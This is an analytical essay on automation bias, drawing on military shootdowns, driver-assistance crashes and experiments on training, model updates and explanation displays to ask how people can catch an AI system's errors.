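On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery received no reply to its electronic request for identification, and its software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. They might have hesitated if someone had told them that a friendly jet landing with a broken identification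 device could look like such a missile.

The US Army had also given operators reasons not to hesitate. Kahn and colleagues report that its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode, and that critics thought the training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. The Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the decision to fire, and the operator confirmed it.

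The US Navy's Aegis system can also fire without a human command, but the Navy has its sailors do more of the identification. Even so, in July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

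Kahn and colleagues present this as a bias against automation, but the crew may not have knowingly overridden the system. The display gave altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. A sailor under attack could easily get that wrong without distrusting the system. The evidence that the Navy taught its crews to be sceptical is also imperfect, since it includes a manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual warns that the identification equipment may well be faulty. Unless sailors know when that is likely, such a warning doesn't help them tell which readings to doubt.

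The Navy crew might not have shot down the airliner if it had trusted its computer more, and the Army crew might have spared the Tornado by trusting its own less, so no general instruction about trust would have suited both. We can't tell from two shootdowns whether the Army's policy or the Navy's is safer overall.

### Drivers and the automation conundrum

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) restates her automation conundrum, which is that the more tasks people hand over to automation, and the more reliable it is, the less likely they are to know what is happening and be able to take over when it fails. The pilots in the simulator fit this description, and so do many drivers. With most driver-assistance systems, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to intervene.

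A 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, involved both inattention and mode confusion. A man driving a Tesla with Autopilot on dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was pressing the accelerator, which stops the car's cruise control from braking but leaves the automatic steering on. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it. The driver said he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible.

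Drivers are also poor judges of their own attention. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% said Autopilot improved their awareness of their surroundings, but 45% said it made them more complacent. She thinks both may be true, because a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more but may stop paying attention. But a review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own awareness had little to do with how aware they were when tested.

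US regulators are still trying to establish how much alerts can fix. Kahn and colleagues report that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. Four months later the agency began investigating whether the update had worked. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. These investigations don't show whether the cars crash more often than they would without automation, because that comparison depends on how far people drive with it and on what roads.

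The conundrum concerns people's ability to take over, not overall safety. When automation is reliable, people also need to take over less often. Airliners became much more automated over several decades, and by 2013 their accident rate was the lowest on record, which the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group attributes partly to automated systems. Endsley also mentions the "lumberjack effect", a colleague's name for automation that improves routine performance but makes the rare failures worse.

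### Learning where a system fails

An operator who can't inspect a system may still learn from experience which cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2019) studies this and uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A pharmacist who knows that the dosing program fails on weights in pounds knows part of its error boundary, even without knowing how the program works.

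Bansal and colleagues recruited online workers for a game in which they judged whether objects from an imaginary production line were faulty. For each object, an AI system made a recommendation that the worker could accept or decline. Workers lost more by accepting a wrong recommendation than they gained by accepting a right one, so they had reason to learn when the system failed. After each decision, they found out whether the system had been right.

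The researchers varied the error boundary and kept the system's accuracy the same. Workers did better when a short rule described the failures, such as one involving only the object's colour rather than several features combined. They also did better when the system failed every time the rule applied, rather than only sometimes, and when the objects had fewer features. People can therefore work better with one system than with another that is equally accurate.

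This was an easy setting to learn in, because the objects had a few visible features and feedback was immediate and always correct. A radiologist may not learn about a missed tumour for a year, if at all, and a chatbot's failures rarely follow a rule as simple as colour. The experiment shows that people can learn where a system fails under good conditions, but it didn't measure how often they do so at work.

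### When a better version makes the results worse

An update can make operators wrong about where a system fails. Suppose a program gets the dose right on all 900 adult prescriptions in a batch of 1,000 but wrong on all 100 children's prescriptions. Pharmacists who have learned this accept its doses for adults and work out the children's by hand, getting 95 of those right. Together, the pharmacists and the program get 995 prescriptions right, compared with 900 for the program alone.

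The vendor then releases a new version, update A in the table. It gets all the children's prescriptions right but gives the wrong dose for 50 adults with kidney disease. The pharmacists don't know this and carry on as before. The table compares update A with two other possible updates, on the assumption that pharmacists get 95% of doses right when they work them out by hand.

| Version | Where the program is wrong | Program alone | With the pharmacists' old habits | Once they know where it fails |
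|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | All 100 children | 900 | 995 | 995 |
| Update A | 50 adults with kidney disease | 950 | 945 | 997.5 |
| Update B | 60 of the 100 children | 940 | 995 | 995 |
| Update C | 50 patients at random | 950 | 950 | 950 |

Update A makes the program more accurate but adds 50 errors to the final results, because the program fails on prescriptions that nobody checks. The pharmacists spend their time on the children's prescriptions, which the program now gets right, and turn five of those right answers into wrong ones. If they knew that the program fails on kidney patients' prescriptions, they would get better results than before with half the manual work.

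Update B is less accurate than update A but does no harm, because all its mistakes are in the group of prescriptions that the pharmacists already check. Learning can't help the pharmacists with update C, because its errors have no pattern they could use to choose which prescriptions to check.

A second paper by Bansal and colleagues from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found the same effect in an experiment. In a similar game, workers got worse results after an update that made the AI system more accurate but introduced errors where they had learned to trust it. The researchers measure how far an update avoids this with a compatibility score:

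compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Update A scores 850 ÷ 900, or about 94%, and update B scores 100%. Update A's 50 errors with the kidney patients lower its score by only about 6 points. Update C scores slightly higher than update A, at 95%, even though the pharmacists could adapt to update A but not to update C. The score measures how well an update suits people's existing habits, not how easily they could learn new ones.

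Bansal and colleagues also examined models that predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. When they retrained the models in the usual way, the new versions made mistakes on cases that the old ones had got right. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The researchers added a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

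The developer chooses λ, where zero gives ordinary training and higher values make the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers. The researchers found they could often make an update much more compatible with only a small loss of accuracy. But a developer who always does this may give up improvements to protect habits that few operators have. If the pharmacists had never noticed the trouble with children's prescriptions and accepted every dose, they would get 950 right with update A and 940 with update B.

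#### Updates every few weeks

Frequent updates may leave operators too little time to learn a system. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites a survey in which 62% of airline pilots said they had needed three to twelve months of ordinary flying to become comfortable with their flight management system. Most office software is easier to learn, but someone who needs three weeks to discover where a program fails, and gets a new version every four weeks, will still spend most of their time with an outdated mental model.

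Endsley warns that users may not know that an AI system has changed if it keeps learning as it encounters new situations. Many AI products change only when their vendors release a new version, so the vendors could announce each change. But a hospital that uses a program over the internet may get a new version without installing anything, and the screen may look the same as before.

Telling the pharmacists that the new version is "more accurate" would not help them, and might encourage them to check even less. The vendor could run both versions on the same test cases and list the kinds of cases where the new one does worse. For update A, the list would contain only adults with kidney disease.

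The hospital can also look for new errors itself. The pharmacists already check the children's prescriptions, so they need to check a sample of the adult ones, which they would normally accept. Update A harmed 50 adults, so if the pharmacists checked a random 50 of the 900 adult prescriptions after the update, and recognised any error they saw, they would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one. If the update had harmed only five adults, the chance would be about 24%. For rare errors like these, the hospital would depend on the vendor having tested that kind of patient.

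## Whether knowledge of AI and training reduce the errors

A hospital that discovers its dosing program now fails on patients with kidney disease will probably want to train its pharmacists. It could teach them general AI knowledge through a course on how AI systems work and why they make mistakes. It could add to their system knowledge by telling them that the program fails on these patients. Or it could give them experience of failures through practice prescriptions on which the program is wrong, so that they see it fail before a patient is at risk.

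People who call for training don't always make clear what kind of knowledge it should provide. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for knowledge of the systems themselves. As quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, it asks for personnel who "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", partly to reduce automation bias. Some laws also oblige organisations to train staff who use AI. The largest studies, however, measure what people know about AI in general.

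### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

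Each person also received a score for AI background, from 0 to 1. The score combined knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (such as having heard about AI in the news) and experience (such as programming or using AI products).

Horowitz and Kahn expected trust in AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at something to overrate their ability. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it. Those who know a little may trust it too much, because they feel they understand it but don't know enough to recognise its limits. Those who know a lot should be able to tell when to question it. The table gives Horowitz and Kahn's predictions of how often people switch their answers after AI advice.

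| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the expected shape, but it shows how often people switch to the advice, not how often they err, and someone who switches less can make more errors. Suppose two people each disagree with the advice 100 times, and the advice is right 50 of those times. One switches 25 times, 20 of them to a right answer, and ends with 65 right answers. The other switches 16 times, 8 of them to a right answer, and ends with 50.

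Many participants also had good reason to switch. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone that poor at the task would sensibly accept the answer of an extensively tested system, and participants couldn't know that its answers were right or wrong at random.

The fall to 16% describes almost nobody. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, and half of all participants had an overall score below 0.2. The published equation seems to give 16% for a perfect score of 1, which no participant reached. At 0.9, about the highest score anyone had, it gives roughly 19%, almost the same as at the bottom. The equation puts the peak at a score of about 0.42, and more than three quarters of participants scored lower than that. For most of them, then, more background went with more switching.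 (In the raw averages the peak comes earlier, near the middle of the sample.)

Horowitz and Kahn also did not measure whether people with a little knowledge were overconfident about it. Their measure of self-confidence is the practice score, which reflects skill at identifying aircraft. The largest rise in the table is for familiarity, which people could gain by following the news. People with more AI background also tended to trust AI more, so they may have switched more because they liked the technology, regardless of how well they thought they understood it.

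A less prominent result from Horowitz and Kahn is more encouraging. Among people who did badly in the practice rounds, switching to the AI's answer was an improvement about 50% of the time at low levels of AI background and nearly 70% of the time at high levels. Unlike the switching rate, this share measures the ability to tell good advice from bad. But there were few people at the top of the scale, and they may also have been better educated or paid more attention to the pictures.

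### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn repeated the experiment with 236 cadets in May 2025, working with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compares the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Its analysis of errors uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to check the answer.

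Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The cadets also knew more about AI, and 33 of them (14%) answered both quiz questions correctly. The researchers compared the two groups without training anyone, and they acknowledge that they can't prove the cadets' education made the difference. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presented the result as an effect of training.

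The percentages understate the risk because they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. In the rounds with wrong advice, the study's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, so the public's error rate is still about twice the cadets'.

#### Did the cadets reject good advice?

The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more likely to accept good advice. That conclusion would matter a great deal for training, but it seems to be based on the wrong counts.

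Most of the 229 cases that the researchers counted as cadets rejecting correct advice were probably trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right and the AI agreed. The cadets had 516 of these trials, so if the advice was correct in about half, they would have rejected it in 229 of 258, or almost 90%. But a person can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer, and the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

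If cadets' first answers were wrong 23% of the time, as in practice, they needed correcting in about 59 of the 258 rounds. They switched in 29, or about half. By the same calculation, the public switched in 78 of about 380 such rounds, or one in five. On these figures, the cadets were better than the public at taking good advice as well as at resisting bad advice. The estimates are rough, because people probably made more mistakes under time pressure than in practice, but they show that the near-equal percentages establish little about algorithm aversion.

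#### What might explain the difference

Knowledge of AI is one possible explanation for the gap between the cadets and the public. Another is skill, since the cadets were much better at the task. The public identified 52% of the practice aircraft, hardly more than by guessing. Someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has less reason to follow an algorithm that labels it hostile. The gap remains after the researchers' model adjusts for practice scores, which counts against skill as the explanation, though five practice rounds give only a crude measure of it.

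The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when chatbots had become common. The researchers attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022, although they also argue that the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little. The cadets got the survey from the director of a course they were taking, which may have made them try harder.

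Two results make AI knowledge a less likely explanation for the difference between cadets and the public. AI background had no detectable effect on errors once the model controlled for which group a person belonged to. If AI knowledge protected people, cadets who knew more about AI should have followed bad advice less often than other cadets. Cadets also switched their answers about half as often as the public, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst. A general reluctance to change answers would produce that pattern even without AI training.

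The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the aid was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the matched civilians switched at almost the same rate either way. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Soldiers who get only brief training on AI might behave more like the civilians.

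### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Training people and then giving them wrong advice is a more direct test. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, with ordinary medical resources and optional advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

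Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The share of first-choice diagnoses that were correct was 18 points higher with error-free advice. These figures are averages over all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference in reasoning scores on the other three would be about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

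This is good evidence that trained doctors can still be misled, but it can't show whether the training helped. Every doctor took the course, so there is nobody to compare them with. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points instead of 14, the course halved the damage. If they would also have lost 14, it achieved nothing. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives its aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias, which doesn't require an untrained group. (Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, likewise enrolled 60 doctors who had all had AI training.)

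The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes even the 14-point gap hard to interpret. Doctors in the comparison group got correct advice on every case, which could help them make diagnoses they would have missed alone. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects that help rather than harm from the bad advice.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26, or about one in seven. The chatbot especially helped students whose first rankings were poor.

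Students whose answers got worse and students whose answers improved both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They apparently noticed its influence but couldn't tell whether it had helped. Again, everyone had attended the lecture, so we can't tell how many would have gone wrong without the lecture. Neither medical study shows whether changing the advice itself would have helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a separate trial.

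### A workshop with an untrained comparison

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in a French middle school with a comparison group, which the medical studies lack. In the study, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop on language models. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who hadn't taken it solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so it tended to give a generic or incomplete answer, but the pupils didn't know this.

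| Behaviour | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that left out information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The difference for complete prompts was small enough to be due to chance. The pupils who had attended were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were slightly better. Their improved judgement matters more than the fall in acceptance, because pupils who had just become more suspicious would not have judged the answers more accurately.

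Besides explaining how language models work, the workshop had pupils discuss flawed outputs. They then took prompts on other subjects, predicted whether each would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Any of these activities might have produced the improvement, so a lecture on language models without them might have done much less.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not individual pupils at random, so the classes may have differed to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if less diligent pupils were more likely to be absent, the results would overstate the workshop's benefit. Pupils also had to remember the lesson for only two days. And they could spot missing information by reading the prompt, whereas nothing on the pharmacist's screen showed that 110 was in pounds.

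### Confidence without accuracy

Before working on the science problems, the French pupils answered a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and found its answers reliable. Their responses didn't reliably predict how they used the chatbot. Adults who rate their own AI knowledge more highly may even show worse judgement.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test and then estimate their own scores. According to the abstract of the published version, which appears in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four. They did this even though the researchers had promised extra pay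 for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident, but their judgements of their own performance were less accurate. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings. These results seem to conflict with the curve from the aircraft survey, on which the best-informed people should be the best calibrated. But the survey and these studies measure different things, since someone can overrate their test score and still follow the right amount of advice.

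A general tendency to overrate oneself could also explain the link between literacy and overconfidence. Neuroscience News describes the AI-literate participants as people who considered themselves more literate. People who overrate themselves will give high answers to both "how well do you understand AI?" and "how many did you get right?", so the two answers will be correlated even if knowledge of AI has no effect on confidence. To find out whether learning about AI makes people overconfident, the researchers would have to teach some participants about AI and not others.

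The overestimate itself is harder to explain away. Most participants sent the chatbot at most one prompt per question, often by pasting in the problem, and then accepted its solution. Someone who hasn't worked through a problem can judge the answer by little more than how well it reads. Operators therefore have reason not to rely on feeling sure, as the pharmacist felt about the 550 milligrams, whether or not they have taken an AI course.

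### Practising with failures

The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the aid's wrong directives even though she had warned them that it could fail. Perhaps a warning has less effect than seeing a failure. Someone who has seen an alarm fail to sound during a fault may remember it and check the gauges more often.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared experiencing an automated aid's failures with being told about them. Twenty-four people operated a simulated industrial process with several tasks at once. The aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced misses, in which the aid failed to raise the alarm. The others were only told that failures might occur.

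Participants who had experienced the alarm missing faults were less complacent about alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and they made about as many commission errors as participants who had only heard about failures. Bahner and colleagues call the effect specific. The participants who experienced misses had learned that the alarm could miss a fault but apparently didn't conclude that a diagnosis could be wrong.

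For the pharmacist, the penicillin that the program did not flag corresponds to a missed alarm, and the dose of 550 milligrams corresponds to a wrong diagnosis. If the finding carries over, pharmacists who practise with missing allergy warnings will start reading the free-text notes but will still approve doses based on the wrong weight. The hospital would need to include both kinds of failure in the practice cases, but it can only include failures that somebody has already discovered, and a new version of the program may introduce others.

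An experiment with 24 participants is too small to be conclusive. With 12 people in each group and one wrong diagnosis per person, it would usually fail to detect even a fall in commission errors from 50% to 25%. The lack of a detected effect on commission errors is therefore weaker evidence than the reduction in omission errors. The task was also a simulation, so missing a fault harmed nobody.

#### How much practice, and how many failures

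Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, from the same Berlin department, also studied what happens when the aid fails during ordinary use. In *Misuse of automation*, they varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. They report that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. This favours training with failures, because it suggests that a few failures might offset a long run of correct outputs.

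The same sensitivity could do harm. The colleague who abandoned the dosing program after one overdose had also experienced a failure, and it led her or him to make more mistakes. Suppose a trainer shows pharmacists 40 prescriptions, 20 of them with wrong doses. The pharmacists may catch more errors afterwards because they have learned to recognize them, or because they now believe the program is wrong half the time. In the second case, they will waste time checking correct doses and may change some of them. Trainers should therefore tell people the real error rate along with the exercise, and count the correct outputs people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

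Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, concluding that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. But training that halved the errors would still be worth having, even though it didn't prevent them all. Simple practice also differs from practice that includes failures, because people rarely see a reliable program fail in everyday use.

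### Knowing where the system fails

General AI knowledge had little chance to help in the aircraft experiments. One quiz question, for example, was about the types of machine learning (supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning), but knowing these doesn't help someone predict when the aid will call a friendly aircraft hostile. Knowledge of the system couldn't have helped with that either, because the researchers chose the aid's wrong answers at random. Participants could rely only on the picture and the description of how much the aid had been tested.

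In the nine-country survey, telling participants that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing made those with above-average trust in AI much more willing to switch, but it had little effect on those with below-average trust. Pharmacists who distrust computers may likewise ignore a table of error rates from their hospital.

The doctors in Pakistan were in a similar position. Since the researchers had planted the errors, familiarity with the model's usual mistakes might not have helped. The 20-hour course could at most get doctors to check the diagnosis, and they still had to know enough medicine to see that it didn't fit the patient.

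Skill at the task seems to offer some protection. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides stronger evidence, because it measured errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

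| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got most cases wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions might wrongly conclude that AI had made experience unnecessary. A two-day course can't provide years of experience, and these radiologists had no specific information about when the suggestions would fail.

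The online workers who judged objects from an imaginary production line could learn when their system failed, and benefited from doing so. But no comparison group took an AI course, so the experiment doesn't show which form of training is more worthwhile.

No experiment described here compares all three of system knowledge, general AI knowledge and practice with failures. The case for system knowledge over general AI knowledge therefore rests mainly on examples such as the weight in pounds, where only a fact about the particular program would have helped. A small controlled experiment supports practice with failures, but it found a benefit for only one kind of error. Studies of general AI knowledge have the most participants and the least consistent results, although the French workshop suggests that teaching about AI can help when it includes practice at judging outputs.

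A direct test would randomly assign operators to no training, a general AI course, facts about their own system, or practice with its failures. Months later, the researchers would plant errors in the system's output, some of a kind covered in training and some of a new kind. General knowledge may be most useful for the new kind. Knowing that the system fails on kidney patients would not help an operator catch its errors on premature babies, but an operator who understands that a model can fail on patients unlike those in its training data might question its results for them.

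Such a test would have to be much larger than most experiments on training so far. If untrained operators followed 18% of wrong outputs and trained ones 8%, about the difference between the civilians and the cadets, researchers who planted one error per person would need roughly 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors per person would reduce that number, but it would also make errors more frequent than they are at work, and operators who keep finding errors tend to keep checking for them.

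## Whether explanations and confidence displays reduce the errors

Instead of training operators, a hospital could change the screen to show how the program arrived at a dose or how likely the dose is to be right. This is the obvious remedy when operators can't see how a program works, and a research field called explainable AI is devoted to it.

The extra information can take several forms. A transparent model is simple enough for the screen to show its whole calculation. An after-the-fact explanation uses a second method to estimate what most influenced a complicated model's output. A confidence figure is the system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. A decide-first interface hides the system's answer until the operator has entered their own.

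The table shows what the pharmacist might see in each case for the patient whose weight of 110 pounds went into the form as 110 kilograms. The second and third rows apply if the hospital has replaced the dosing formula with a neural network.

| Display | What the screen shows | Whether it could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | "5 mg × 110 kg = 550 mg" | Yes, if the pharmacist notices that 110 kg doesn't fit this patient |
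| After-the-fact explanation | "550 mg. Main influence: body weight" | Probably not, because it mentions the weight without giving it |
| Confidence figure | "550 mg. Confidence: 96%" | No, because 110 kg is a plausible weight for an adult |
| Decide-first interface | "Enter your dose", and then "Recommended: 550 mg" | Yes if the pharmacist takes the weight from the ward chart, no if they take it from the admission form |

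### A formula in plain view

Showing people a model's formula helps them understand the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these figures, and others saw only the resulting price. Another version used eight features instead of two but gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the display, not the advice.

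In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the prices it would produce. They didn't follow it any more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because the bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

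These participants understood the system in the sense that they knew its formula and could apply it. Apparently they were so occupied with the formula that they overlooked the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. To test this, the researchers showed some people a message in red pointing out the combination. Those people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a detectable difference.

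That message was always right because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. A hospital would need another program to flag unusual cases, and that program might well miss an adult whose weight was wrongly recorded as 110 kilograms.

These experiments are better evidence against clutter than against showing calculations, since the eight-feature formula, which put the most information on the screen, led to the least accurate estimates. The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee however well they did, and the display gave them many figures to take in. A pharmacist who sees "5 mg × 110 kg" has only one line to read, which contains the mistake.

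### Explanations added afterwards

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in this evidence: in the studies they reviewed, the system was more accurate than the people, so even an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the system more often would have improved their decisions.

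One study used tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system alone 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. When the system also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer, they reached 88%. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

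Explanations tended to make people more likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the totals. With the book reviews, however, explanations seemed to help people reject wrong answers. Most people found those reviews easy, so they may have seen the system make obvious mistakes and become wary of it.

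Better explanations, for which one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers also showed people the case for both answers whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less on those reviews, as intended, but doubting an answer helps only if they can find a better one, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

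#### Heat maps and biased advice

Clinicians have more at stake than online workers and know more about the task. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and for others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

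| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. With the biased model, heat maps recovered 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment doesn't prove that they are useless. But even if the true benefit were 7.2 points, clinicians with heat maps would still have been about four points less accurate than without AI.

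One of the biased models rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps for such predictions highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician who knew that models sometimes pick up on age through the bones would have had a strong clue to the bias. Others may have taken a bright patch on the X-ray as a sign that the model had detected pneumonia. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction, but the clinician has to work out what the model detected there and whether it makes sense.

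### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

A radiologist who wants to check a heat map still has to read the X-ray, so the heat map saves little work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is why so many explanations have failed to reduce overreliance. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so if judging the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people will often accept the AI's answer without doing either.

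In one experiment, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes (10 and 25 squares across), the drawn route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In mazes 50 squares across, it reduced how often they did. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker. In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow (a drawn route was easier to use than one written out as "left, up, right, up") and when a correct answer earned them more money.

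A good explanation reduces the effort of checking. In the example given earlier with the rule for when a check is worth making, the average check took 10 units of effort and saved 8, so it wasn't worth making. An explanation that cut the effort to 5 would make it worthwhile to check every case. An explanation that took 3 units to read and didn't shorten the check would raise the total to 13.

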